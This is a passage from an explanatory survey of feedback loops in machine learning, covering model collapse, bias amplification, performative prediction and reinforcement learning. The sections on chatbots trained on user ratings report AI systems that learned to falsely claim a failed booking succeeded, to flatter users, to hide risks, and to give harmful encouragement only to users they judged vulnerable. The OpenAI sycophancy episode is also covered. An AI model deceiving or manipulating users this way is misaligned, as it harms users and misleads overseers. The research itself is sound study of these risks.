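Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied retraining in which each generation learns from the whole original dataset plus some output from the previous model. They proved that retraining converges to the best available model if the first model is already close to it and the ratio of generated to real data is low enough. If the best available model matches the real data perfectly, this ratio must be below one half, which means less than a third of the training data is generated. The limit is stricter if the match is worse. With a finite dataset of n examples, the models stay near the best one, and the distance due to sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

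Bertrand and colleagues compare their theorem with the original performative prediction theorem for retraining, which requires a strongly convex loss everywhere. Their theorem needs assumptions only near the best model, but it guarantees convergence only from starting points near that model.

The experiments tested image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and on 70,000 photographs of faces. Models that trained only on generated images deteriorated. When the training data also included the real images, one type of generator remained stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal amounts of real and generated data. On faces, it was stable only when the ratio of generated to real images was below one half. The theorem's limit is sufficient for stability, but the CIFAR-10 result suggests that it can be stricter than necessary.

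Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most demonstrations of collapse involve discarding the old data in each round, although text on the web accumulates. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The next model made worse predictions on the original kind of story when the team replaced the old data with this new dataset, but predictions stayed as good or improved when they added it to all the earlier data.

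Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, so the team tried replacing the old data with larger and larger sets of generated stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly. A simple case where each model fits a straight line to noisy data shows why. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Model | Replace the data each time | Replace with a growing set | Keep all data |
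|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of sampling error. When the developer keeps all the data instead, the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error, relative to the first model's, is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The first term is the first model's own error, which keeping old data does not remove.

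The results were less reassuring for images. On a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, error still rose slowly when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as an error that grows without limit, and note that other researchers use the word differently. By their definition, a model can avoid collapse while losing rare details, a loss that Shumailov and colleagues would call early collapse.

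### How quickly fresh data correct an error

These experiments start with correct data and ask whether the loop spoils it. Hardt asks how quickly a loop can correct a model that starts out wrong. Each new training set contains a share λ of text from the current model and a share 1 − λ of fresh human text. For a given context, let P* be the true distribution of the next token in human text and Pₜ the model's distribution after t rounds. With unlimited data, the next model matches its training set exactly:

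Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

Each round multiplies the error by λ, so λᵗ of the initial error remains after t rounds. If 90% of the data is synthetic (λ = 0.9), about 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. A model that began by giving hoopoes 2% instead of 1% would then give them 1.12%. The fresh text acts as the stable signal, and the loop settles on P*, not an enlarged version of it.

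The fresh share can also vary from round to round. Unless the first model is already correct or some round uses only fresh data, the error shrinks to zero if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity. For example, if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial size. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to about 0.64, and the error never falls below half of its initial size.

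Correction is much slower if the developer keeps all old data. Each round then multiplies the error by

1 − (fresh data added this round) / (size of the whole pool)

The pool keeps growing, so the same amount of fresh text has less and less effect. If every round adds the same amount of data and a share f of each addition is fresh, the error shrinks in proportion to t⁻ᶠ, where t is the number of rounds. Suppose the initial pool is as large as one round's addition and 10% of each addition is fresh. After 20 rounds, 77% of the initial error remains, compared with 12% if the developer uses only the newest data. With the full pool, 52% remains after 1,000 rounds.

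The initial error now disappears completely if and only if the fractions found by dividing each round's fresh human text by the size of the pool at that time add up to infinity. Adding constant amounts each round satisfies this condition. But if the amount of generated text doubled every round while the amount of human text stayed the same, part of the initial error would be permanent.

This is consistent with the finding that accumulation helps. Keeping old data limits the damage from sampling error, but it also keeps earlier models' mistakes in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with correct data and then added only model output, so their models had little to correct. A developer whose early models were badly biased would have more reason to discard their output.

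Hardt's formulas leave out sampling error, so they predict that a model trained only on its own output will not change, but with finite data it would stop naming hoopoes. Fresh data make such losses temporary. If people supply 10 of the 100 names in each round, hoopoes can still disappear, but each later round has a 10% chance of bringing them back. Hardt also assumes that the data cover every relevant context and that developers add the model's output as it comes, without favouring the likeliest text.

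### When generated labels exaggerate a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when a model's outputs do not reproduce its training data faithfully. In their example, some people use a model to tag the photographs they post, and its developers later collect those photographs and tags as training data.

Suppose the training set contains 3,000 photographs of female healthcare workers, of whom 2,000 are nurses and 1,000 are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. Each round adds 1,000 new photographs with the same proportions. People correctly tag 200 of them, and the model tags the other 800. If the model always chooses the more likely tag, it tags all 800 women as nurses. After one round, 73% of the tags in the dataset are "nurse", and over further rounds this share rises toward 93%.

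A model could instead choose tags at random in the same proportions as its training data. It would tag about two-thirds of the women as nurses, and the dataset would keep its original balance on average. But it would tag only 56% of the photographs correctly, whereas the model that always chooses "nurse" is right 67% of the time but makes the dataset more biased.

Most models fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a model exaggerates the share of nurses in its training data by 2 percentage points. Let D be the share in the dataset once it has settled. New data then have the same share as old data, so, in percentage points,

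D = 0.2 × 66.7 + 0.8 × (D + 2)

This gives D = 74.7, and the model labels 76.7% of the women as nurses. The exaggeration has grown from 2 points to 10 because people supply only one in five new tags.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a general version of this result. If training never changes the bias of the data by more than δ, whatever labels the data have, and each round adds m human labels and k generated ones, the total amplification is at most

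δ(m + k)/m

This holds for any number of rounds, as long as δ does not increase as the dataset grows. For the model that always outputs "nurse", δ is at least 33 points, so the bound is above 100% and provides no guarantee.

A test of the bound used CIFAR images, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds with 80% model-generated labels, the share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Classifiers that fit their training data very closely tend to reproduce its label proportions in uncertain cases, even though they always output their highest-scoring label.

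The result was very different for imSitu, a set of photographs of everyday activities. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. The average share of women was 70%, but the first model predicted women in 90% of cases. After 16 rounds, this figure had risen to 97% when 80% of the labels were generated, and to 95% when half were. In activities dominated by men, the model came to predict men more often.

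For text, they compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. They trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive writing. After 13 rounds, the average number per text had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Training the model five times as long lowered the final figure for beam search to 0.8, because the model then matched the proportions of its training data more closely. But the longer training also raised its perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, so few developers would use this remedy.

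Learners that change their own training data do not always make it worse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a structured dataset, although its theory covers only simplified networks.

### Loops that pass through people

All of these analyses treat human text as independent of the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They argue that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to people and then learn them again, until false beliefs are confidently held and hard to change. Some of this learning happens through training on user ratings, which the next section covers.

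In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making independent measurements and consults an AI system that combines everyone's current estimates. People treat its answer as new evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, then report the result to the system, which includes it in its next answer.

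The outcome depends on the product of the number of people, the weight the system gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the system's belief. Everyone eventually finds the right answer if the product is 1 or less, but they settle on a wrong one if it is above 1. For example, if the system gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.2, the product is 0.8 when each person gives the system a weight of 0.04, and 1.2 when each gives it 0.06. Above 1, confidence in old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so early measurement errors become permanent.

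A weight of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough to meet the condition for 100 people. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition does not necessarily hold for millions of users. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion.

The team then simulated 100 people and an AI authority, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The people's starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's views, and the people revised their own. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can remove disagreement. However, the team told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them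 no new evidence. Because one model played every part, its biases may also explain some of the agreement.

For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, especially those about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine, although some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two effects were statistically significant.

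Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The evidence covers only three version changes, and other things may have changed at the same time. A new version's style or abilities might also narrow what people write about, even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. A narrower range of topics in chat messages does not show that people's beliefs have become more alike, let alone false. The team suggests a randomized experiment with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers, similar to the one that reordered search results.

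The share of generated text in real training sets is also uncertain. Researchers chose the share in the experiments described in this section, but there appears to be no reliable public figure for the training data of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Future of AI Models* (2025) states that a growing part of web datasets is synthetic, but that does not quantify the share. Shumailov and colleagues consider it unclear how anyone could track generated text at scale. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers watermarked the output of their translation system to avoid training on it, but watermarking identifies only text from developers who cooperate. The web also mixes the output of many models, which *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies.

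Hardt's formula can't show how much of an initial error will remain without a figure for λ, the synthetic share of the training data. After 20 rounds, less than a millionth of the error would remain if the share were 50%, but 82% would remain if it were 99%. If Qiu and colleagues are right, even a perfect detector of generated text would not be enough to measure λ, because it would count an essay as fresh human data even if the writer had taken the argument from a chatbot.

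## Systems that gain by changing the people they predict

Most of the loops described so far change people only as a side effect. The invented bank, for example, fits each model to the latest defaults and ignores the defaults that the next surcharge will cause. Other systems score better by changing people, and this can happen without anyone intending it. When developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, the ratings can rise because its answers improve or because its users change. A user who has come to believe what the chatbot tells her may rate it more highly for repeating it.

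### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two cases by splitting performative risk in two. Suppose model φ is in use and a developer considers replacing it with θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in that loss when the current data are replaced by the data that result from deploying the new model. If the bracket is negative, deployment has changed the data in a way that lowers the model's loss, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

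Suppose the bank considers replacing its stable prediction of 16.7% with its optimal one of no defaults, which removes the surcharge. On current data, the new prediction has a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.139 for the old one, so a developer who retrains would reject it. But once the surcharge is gone, the loss falls to 0.1. The bracket is therefore −0.067, which more than makes up for the worse fit. The split shows where a gain comes from, but not whether it is good for anyone. Borrowers benefit from steering in this case, whereas in the coin example the optimal model steered by exaggerating its predictions.

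Repeated retraining lowers only the first term. It may still change people a great deal, as the simulated recommenders did when they drove interests to extremes, but the developer does not select a model because of that change. A method that searches for the performative optimum lowers the whole sum, so it steers people whenever doing so makes the sum smaller.

How much a firm can gain this way depends on how much it can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this with performative power:

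P = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average over participants u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is a participant's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. An investigator has to choose which actions and participants to consider and how to measure distance. Suppose the most influential change a video platform could make to its ranking would alter daily viewing by 30 minutes for a fifth of its users and not affect the rest. The platform's power is then 6 minutes, the average change across all users.

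Under suitable conditions, a firm that only fits its model to current data has a performative risk at most ξP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and ξ depends on how quickly the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a seller too small to affect the market price. In a simple economic model, performative power is highest for a monopoly, increases with personalized predictions, and falls to zero when two firms compete with perfectly interchangeable services, which few real platforms offer.

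Because performative power is an average, it can miss influence concentrated on a few people. A chatbot that shifts the opinions of 2% of its users by 50 points and has no effect on the rest has the same performative power as one that shifts every user's opinions by one point.

### Incentives that nobody designed

A learner can begin to steer the people it predicts even if its designers never change its loss function. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if enough training would lead the learner to act on it. Their two tests are so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it.

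In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but it removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next round.

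Gradient descent does not normally learn this strategy. Each step responds only to the error in the current round, which on average pulls the second prediction towards 0. The benefit is a lower error on a different number one round later, and the gradient does not include that effect.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, which should make it defect every time.

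Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The team then added population-based training, an automated way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and compares them after a fixed number of rounds. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, large populations often failed the tests.

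The outer loop brings out the behaviour because it compares learners after their earlier choices have had consequences. If one learner's second prediction drifts above 0.5, its overall error at the next comparison can be lower than the other learners', so the outer loop copies it without any learner having to plan ahead. Failures were more common when populations were larger, because they contained more unusual learners, and when comparisons were more frequent, because the outer loop had more chances to copy those learners.

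Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be 0 instead of −½, which makes it look like a better learner. The same correlation skewed Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds although the team had set it to ignore future rewards.

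Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves the learners between separate copies of the environment after each round, so a learner that gives up reward now to improve the next round passes the benefit to a rival. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with a comparison after every round, where cooperation still reached 20%.

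Context swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, where showing users a type of article increased their interest in it and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and altered the mix of users more quickly. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained this way had caused more change than ordinary ones, but only above 60%. The simulation's rules made some change inevitable, so only the additional change is evidence of a revealed incentive.

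Companies run a similar outer loop when they use A/B tests to choose between versions of a product. Suppose a platform assigns two recommenders to separate groups of users for three months and keeps the one that gets more clicks in the final week. If one recommender has made its users easier to please, it will have an advantage, even if both recommenders' objectives cover only the next click. The longer each group stays with the same version, the more the comparison resembles population-based training.

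### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Making every part of the system short-sighted, including the tests, prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences can change in response to a system's actions. The system counts as influencing those preferences if they develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person's preferences.

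In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which lowers the system's total reward by 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one adds 100 points. Influencing Bob increases the total only if the system adds up rewards over at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back after switching. If the average reward obtainable after the switch is higher than any obtainable without it, a system that adds up momentary rewards over a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to cause the switch.

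Clickbait has the opposite pattern. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click uses clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon avoids it because lost trust eventually lowers its reward. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A developer who shortens the horizon thus removes influence that takes time to benefit the system, but also removes evidence of harm that takes time to appear. Context swapping seems to have the same drawback. If users rotated between versions of a recommender, much of the distrust caused by one version's clickbait would count against the other versions.

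### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Developers have usually trained chatbots on judgements from paid annotators, but users provide plentiful ratings for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns from user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by other language models, and the team retrained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings.

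The conversations covered four situations, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they gave good ratings for encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, because users could not see the error. It learned to agree strongly with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

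Only some of these behaviours are steering in the strict sense. A chatbot that flatters existing opinions has learned what its raters like, and its ratings would improve even if nobody's opinions changed. In the smoking case, by contrast, the ratings improve after the chatbot changes what the user does. Each conversation in the experiment lasted only one or two exchanges, and the simulated users did not carry habits from one round of training to the next. The study therefore tests whether training on ratings can produce manipulation, but not whether a population gradually becomes easier to manipulate.

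The most worrying result comes from conversations modelled on therapy, in which Williams and colleagues had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

A calculation with invented figures shows why training favours giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose such encouragement gains a chatbot one point from a vulnerable user and loses it one from anyone else. If two of 100 users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone loses 96 points overall, while encouraging only those two gains 2. A chatbot that tells users apart more accurately therefore loses fewer points for bad advice. This behaviour can also be hard to see in average scores. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on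 standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. It often helped, but none of its four versions was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter classified these answers as harmless, and they still avoided the bad rating that came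 with admitting an error. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter could detect the harmful answers, but borderline cases remained in the training data, and the chatbot still learned from them to give harmful answers.

Simulated users may well exaggerate the effect. The team decided what the vulnerable users would reward, and they describe the set-up for the smoking conversations as unrealistic. They argue that typical users need not behave like the simulated ones, because a small minority is enough to produce the result. The targeting showed little sign of weakening when they made that minority even smaller. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which language models learned to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

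The simulation shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it will. Real people rate less consistently than the simulated minority did, so a pattern in the ratings of one user in fifty would be weaker and take much more data to learn. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have enough data.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

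OpenAI trains its chatbot on several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

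The checks before release failed much as Williams and colleagues' experiment would suggest. The model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data were favourable. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

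The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing New York Times reporting, adds that the winning version in the A/B tests did well because users returned more often. According to this account, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. If so, OpenAI was selecting between models by what users did over several days, which is the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied.

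People's reactions to earlier versions of ChatGPT became part of the reward for a later one, so one important link in a data loop existed in a product with 500 million weekly users. The episode also shows that a change can do well in user ratings and A/B tests even though the developer soon regards it as harmful.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is much weaker evidence of steering. OpenAI did not report how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, and it made several other changes at the same time. If users already liked being agreed with, that would be enough to explain the favourable test, without the model having changed anyone. OpenAI also withdrew the update before it could become clear whether several rounds of retraining would have made the problem worse. Some of the trouble began before this update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports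 that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Shortly after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer-term focus should help with flattery that users later regret, as it does with clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution, because this focus can also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies its users.

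### Whose preferences should count

Long-term satisfaction is an ambiguous goal when preferences change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order some. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might have spent the months in between easing her worries about her health. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

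Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging such a system. They test the standards partly on Bob and partly on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

| Standard | What the system maximizes | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | Satisfaction at each step, by the person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob to conspiracy theories if it counts three steps or more |
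| Final | Satisfaction with every step, by the person's preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if it counts only one step |
| Initial | Satisfaction with every step, by the person's preferences at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, pulls him back whenever he changes his mind |
| Natural | Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Pushes Derek into a life he hates |
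| Constrained | Moment-by-moment satisfaction, with no effect on how preferences develop | Often does nothing, and could not help anyone improve their preferences |
| Short-sighted | Satisfaction at the current step only | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | Satisfaction by one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Pushes Derek into poetry if his ambition is the correct preference |
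| Unambiguous | Benefits that no possible version of the person would rate below inaction | Often does nothing, even where most people would welcome the influence |

Several of these standards resemble existing practice. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over time uses moment-by-moment preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that point. Training a chatbot on annotators' judgements is closer to the final standard, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them. The initial standard applies when a developer learns a user's preferences once and then optimizes long conversations to satisfy them. A therapy chatbot optimized this way would encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought if he approved of them at the start.

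The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences, and how they change, are fully known. They think this strengthens their case, because the standards conflict even without uncertainty. Mathematics alone also cannot resolve the conflict. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first lesson but loves all the later ones. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy-theory example, but many people would now want the system to persist.

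The opposite objection to the one about simulated users is that good advice changes people too, and a tutor or therapist who left everyone's beliefs and preferences alone would be useless. Krueger and colleagues accept this. Their example of desirable influence is a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision, which makes its own predictions false by preventing crashes. They also distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. They usually prefer removing the incentive, because that leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

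The objection shows that a rule against all influence would be wrong, but it does not justify rewarding a system for the approval of the people it influences. The collision warning can be judged by the number of crashes, which does not depend on what drivers think of it. A school could score a mathematics tutor by its pupils' results in an independent exam. If the school used pupils' satisfaction instead, the tutor could score well just by making them feel that they understood. A chatbot that gives advice about loneliness or religion has no equivalent of the exam, and its developers may have little to judge it by except what users say and whether they come back.

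## Agents that keep learning from experiences they choose

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error supplies its own data, because each step it takes determines what its sensors record next, whereas a chatbot trained on ratings needs data from its users. The robot's method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction. Repeated retraining corresponds to the agent collecting a batch of experience, working out the best behaviour for that batch, and using that behaviour to collect the next one.

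### Reward, value and policy

The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. A value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation onwards, usually with a discount on later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

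After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount factor × estimate for next situation − old estimate)

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the action brings a reward of 2, and the agent values the next situation at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. A step size of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 5 to the target, to 5.24. Because the target includes the agent's own estimate of the next situation, an error about one situation can spread to the situations that lead to it.

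An agent's estimates shape its policy, the policy selects its experiences, and those experiences update the estimates. An agent that underrates a situation may avoid it and never learn that its estimate was too low, as in the hot stove effect.

The loop is easiest to analyse if the policy never changes. *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (Perkins and Precup, 2002) relies on an earlier proof that the estimates then converge if the agent computes them as a weighted sum of features and its step sizes meet standard conditions. But when the features cannot represent every value exactly, the final estimates depend on how often the policy visits each situation, so two policies can lead to different estimates for the same action.

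### When the policy follows the estimates

Suppose a delivery robot can make each trip fast or slowly. A slow trip always pays 5. A fast trip pays more when the battery is full, but it drains the battery. If the robot makes a share p of its trips fast, a fast trip pays 10 − 8p on average. The robot has no battery gauge and learns a single value for fast trips. It values each trip only by what that trip pays.

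The robot chooses whichever speed looks better but makes 10% of its trips at the other speed to explore. If it starts with 10% fast trips, they earn 9.2 on average, so it switches to 90% fast trips. The battery is then usually low and fast trips earn 2.8 on average, so it switches back, and this cycle continues forever. More data would not help, because each estimate is correct for the policy that produced it. The robot earns 4.22 per trip on average, less than if it always went slowly.

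Suppose the robot changes its behaviour more gradually. It makes half its trips fast if the two speeds look equally good, and adds 5 percentage points for each unit by which fast trips look better. Starting from 10%, the share of fast trips goes to 71%, then 47%, 56% and 52%, before settling near 54%.

Perkins and Precup proved a general version of this result. Their agent evaluates one policy until its estimates converge, then derives the next policy from them. The policies converge to the same limit from any starting point if every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy is not too sensitive to changes in the estimates. The minimum probability is a form of coverage. The low sensitivity makes each round a contraction, as weak feedback does in repeated retraining.

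The theorem does not specify how slowly the policy must change, because that depends on the environment. For the robot, a change in p changes the estimate for fast trips by 8 times as much, so p must change by less than an eighth, or 12.5 percentage points, for each unit of change in the estimate. A designer who did not know this limit could follow Perkins and Precup's suggestion to start with a responsive policy and make it less responsive whenever successive changes fail to shrink.

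The theorem also does not guarantee a good final policy. The robot earns 5.38 per trip with 54% fast trips, but would earn 5.78 with 31%. A policy that responds slowly to its estimates cannot fully exploit them even when they are right. The proof applies only to estimates that are weighted sums of features, so it does not extend to the neural networks in most modern agents.

### When the environment responds as well

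Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments whose rules change in response to the policy. For example, pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are common. The rules governing the robot's battery, by contrast, stay the same whatever the robot does. Performative stability and optimality are defined for policies as they are for models, except that the goal is the highest reward instead of the lowest loss.

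An example from Mandal and colleagues, adapted here to a farm, shows how a stable policy can differ from the best one. Each season a farmer plants wheat or clover. Clover enriches the soil for wheat, but the price of clover falls as the farmer grows more of it. If the farmer plants clover in a share θ of seasons, wheat pays 0.5 + 0.2θ and clover pays 0.5 − 0.2θ. Planting only wheat is stable because both crops then pay 0.5, so switching gains nothing. Planting clover one season in four earns the highest possible average, 0.525. But wheat then pays 0.55 and clover 0.45, so an agent retrained on those records would stop planting clover, and its income would fall back to 0.5.

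Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the designer adds a penalty to the agent's objective. To calculate the penalty, the designer squares how often the agent takes each action in each situation and adds up the results, so it favours policies that spread their visits evenly. The penalty has to be stronger if the environment is more sensitive to the policy, if there are more situations, or if the agent looks further ahead.

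The required penalty can be extremely large. With ten situations, a discount factor of 0.9, and sensitivities of 0.01 for rewards and 0.001 for the probabilities of moving between situations, the formula gives a penalty strength of about 266,000. If no single reward exceeds 1, such an agent would almost ignore reward and spread its visits evenly.

In the experiments, a learner guided a figure across a grid with dangerous squares, while other players could give up some reward to override its moves. After each round, the learner retrained and the other players adjusted to its new policy. A penalty strength of 1 could be enough for retraining to converge. Retraining failed to converge when the penalty was too weak, or when the other players responded so abruptly that a slight change in the learner's policy could reverse their actions.

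An agent that learns from a finite amount of experience needs coverage too. Mandal and colleagues require that the best policy for the changed environment never take an action in a situation more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. If the deployed policy never tries an action that the best policy would take, no finite B exists. The amount of data needed for their guarantee grows with the square of B, so an agent that tries an action a tenth as often may need 100 times as much data.

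*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theory to larger problems, and its result for finite data again relies on bounded coverage. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining, as a bank might wait for applicants to adjust to its current lending policy before changing it. All of these methods aim for stability, as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. That paper looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimum instead.

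### Early experience that later data do not correct

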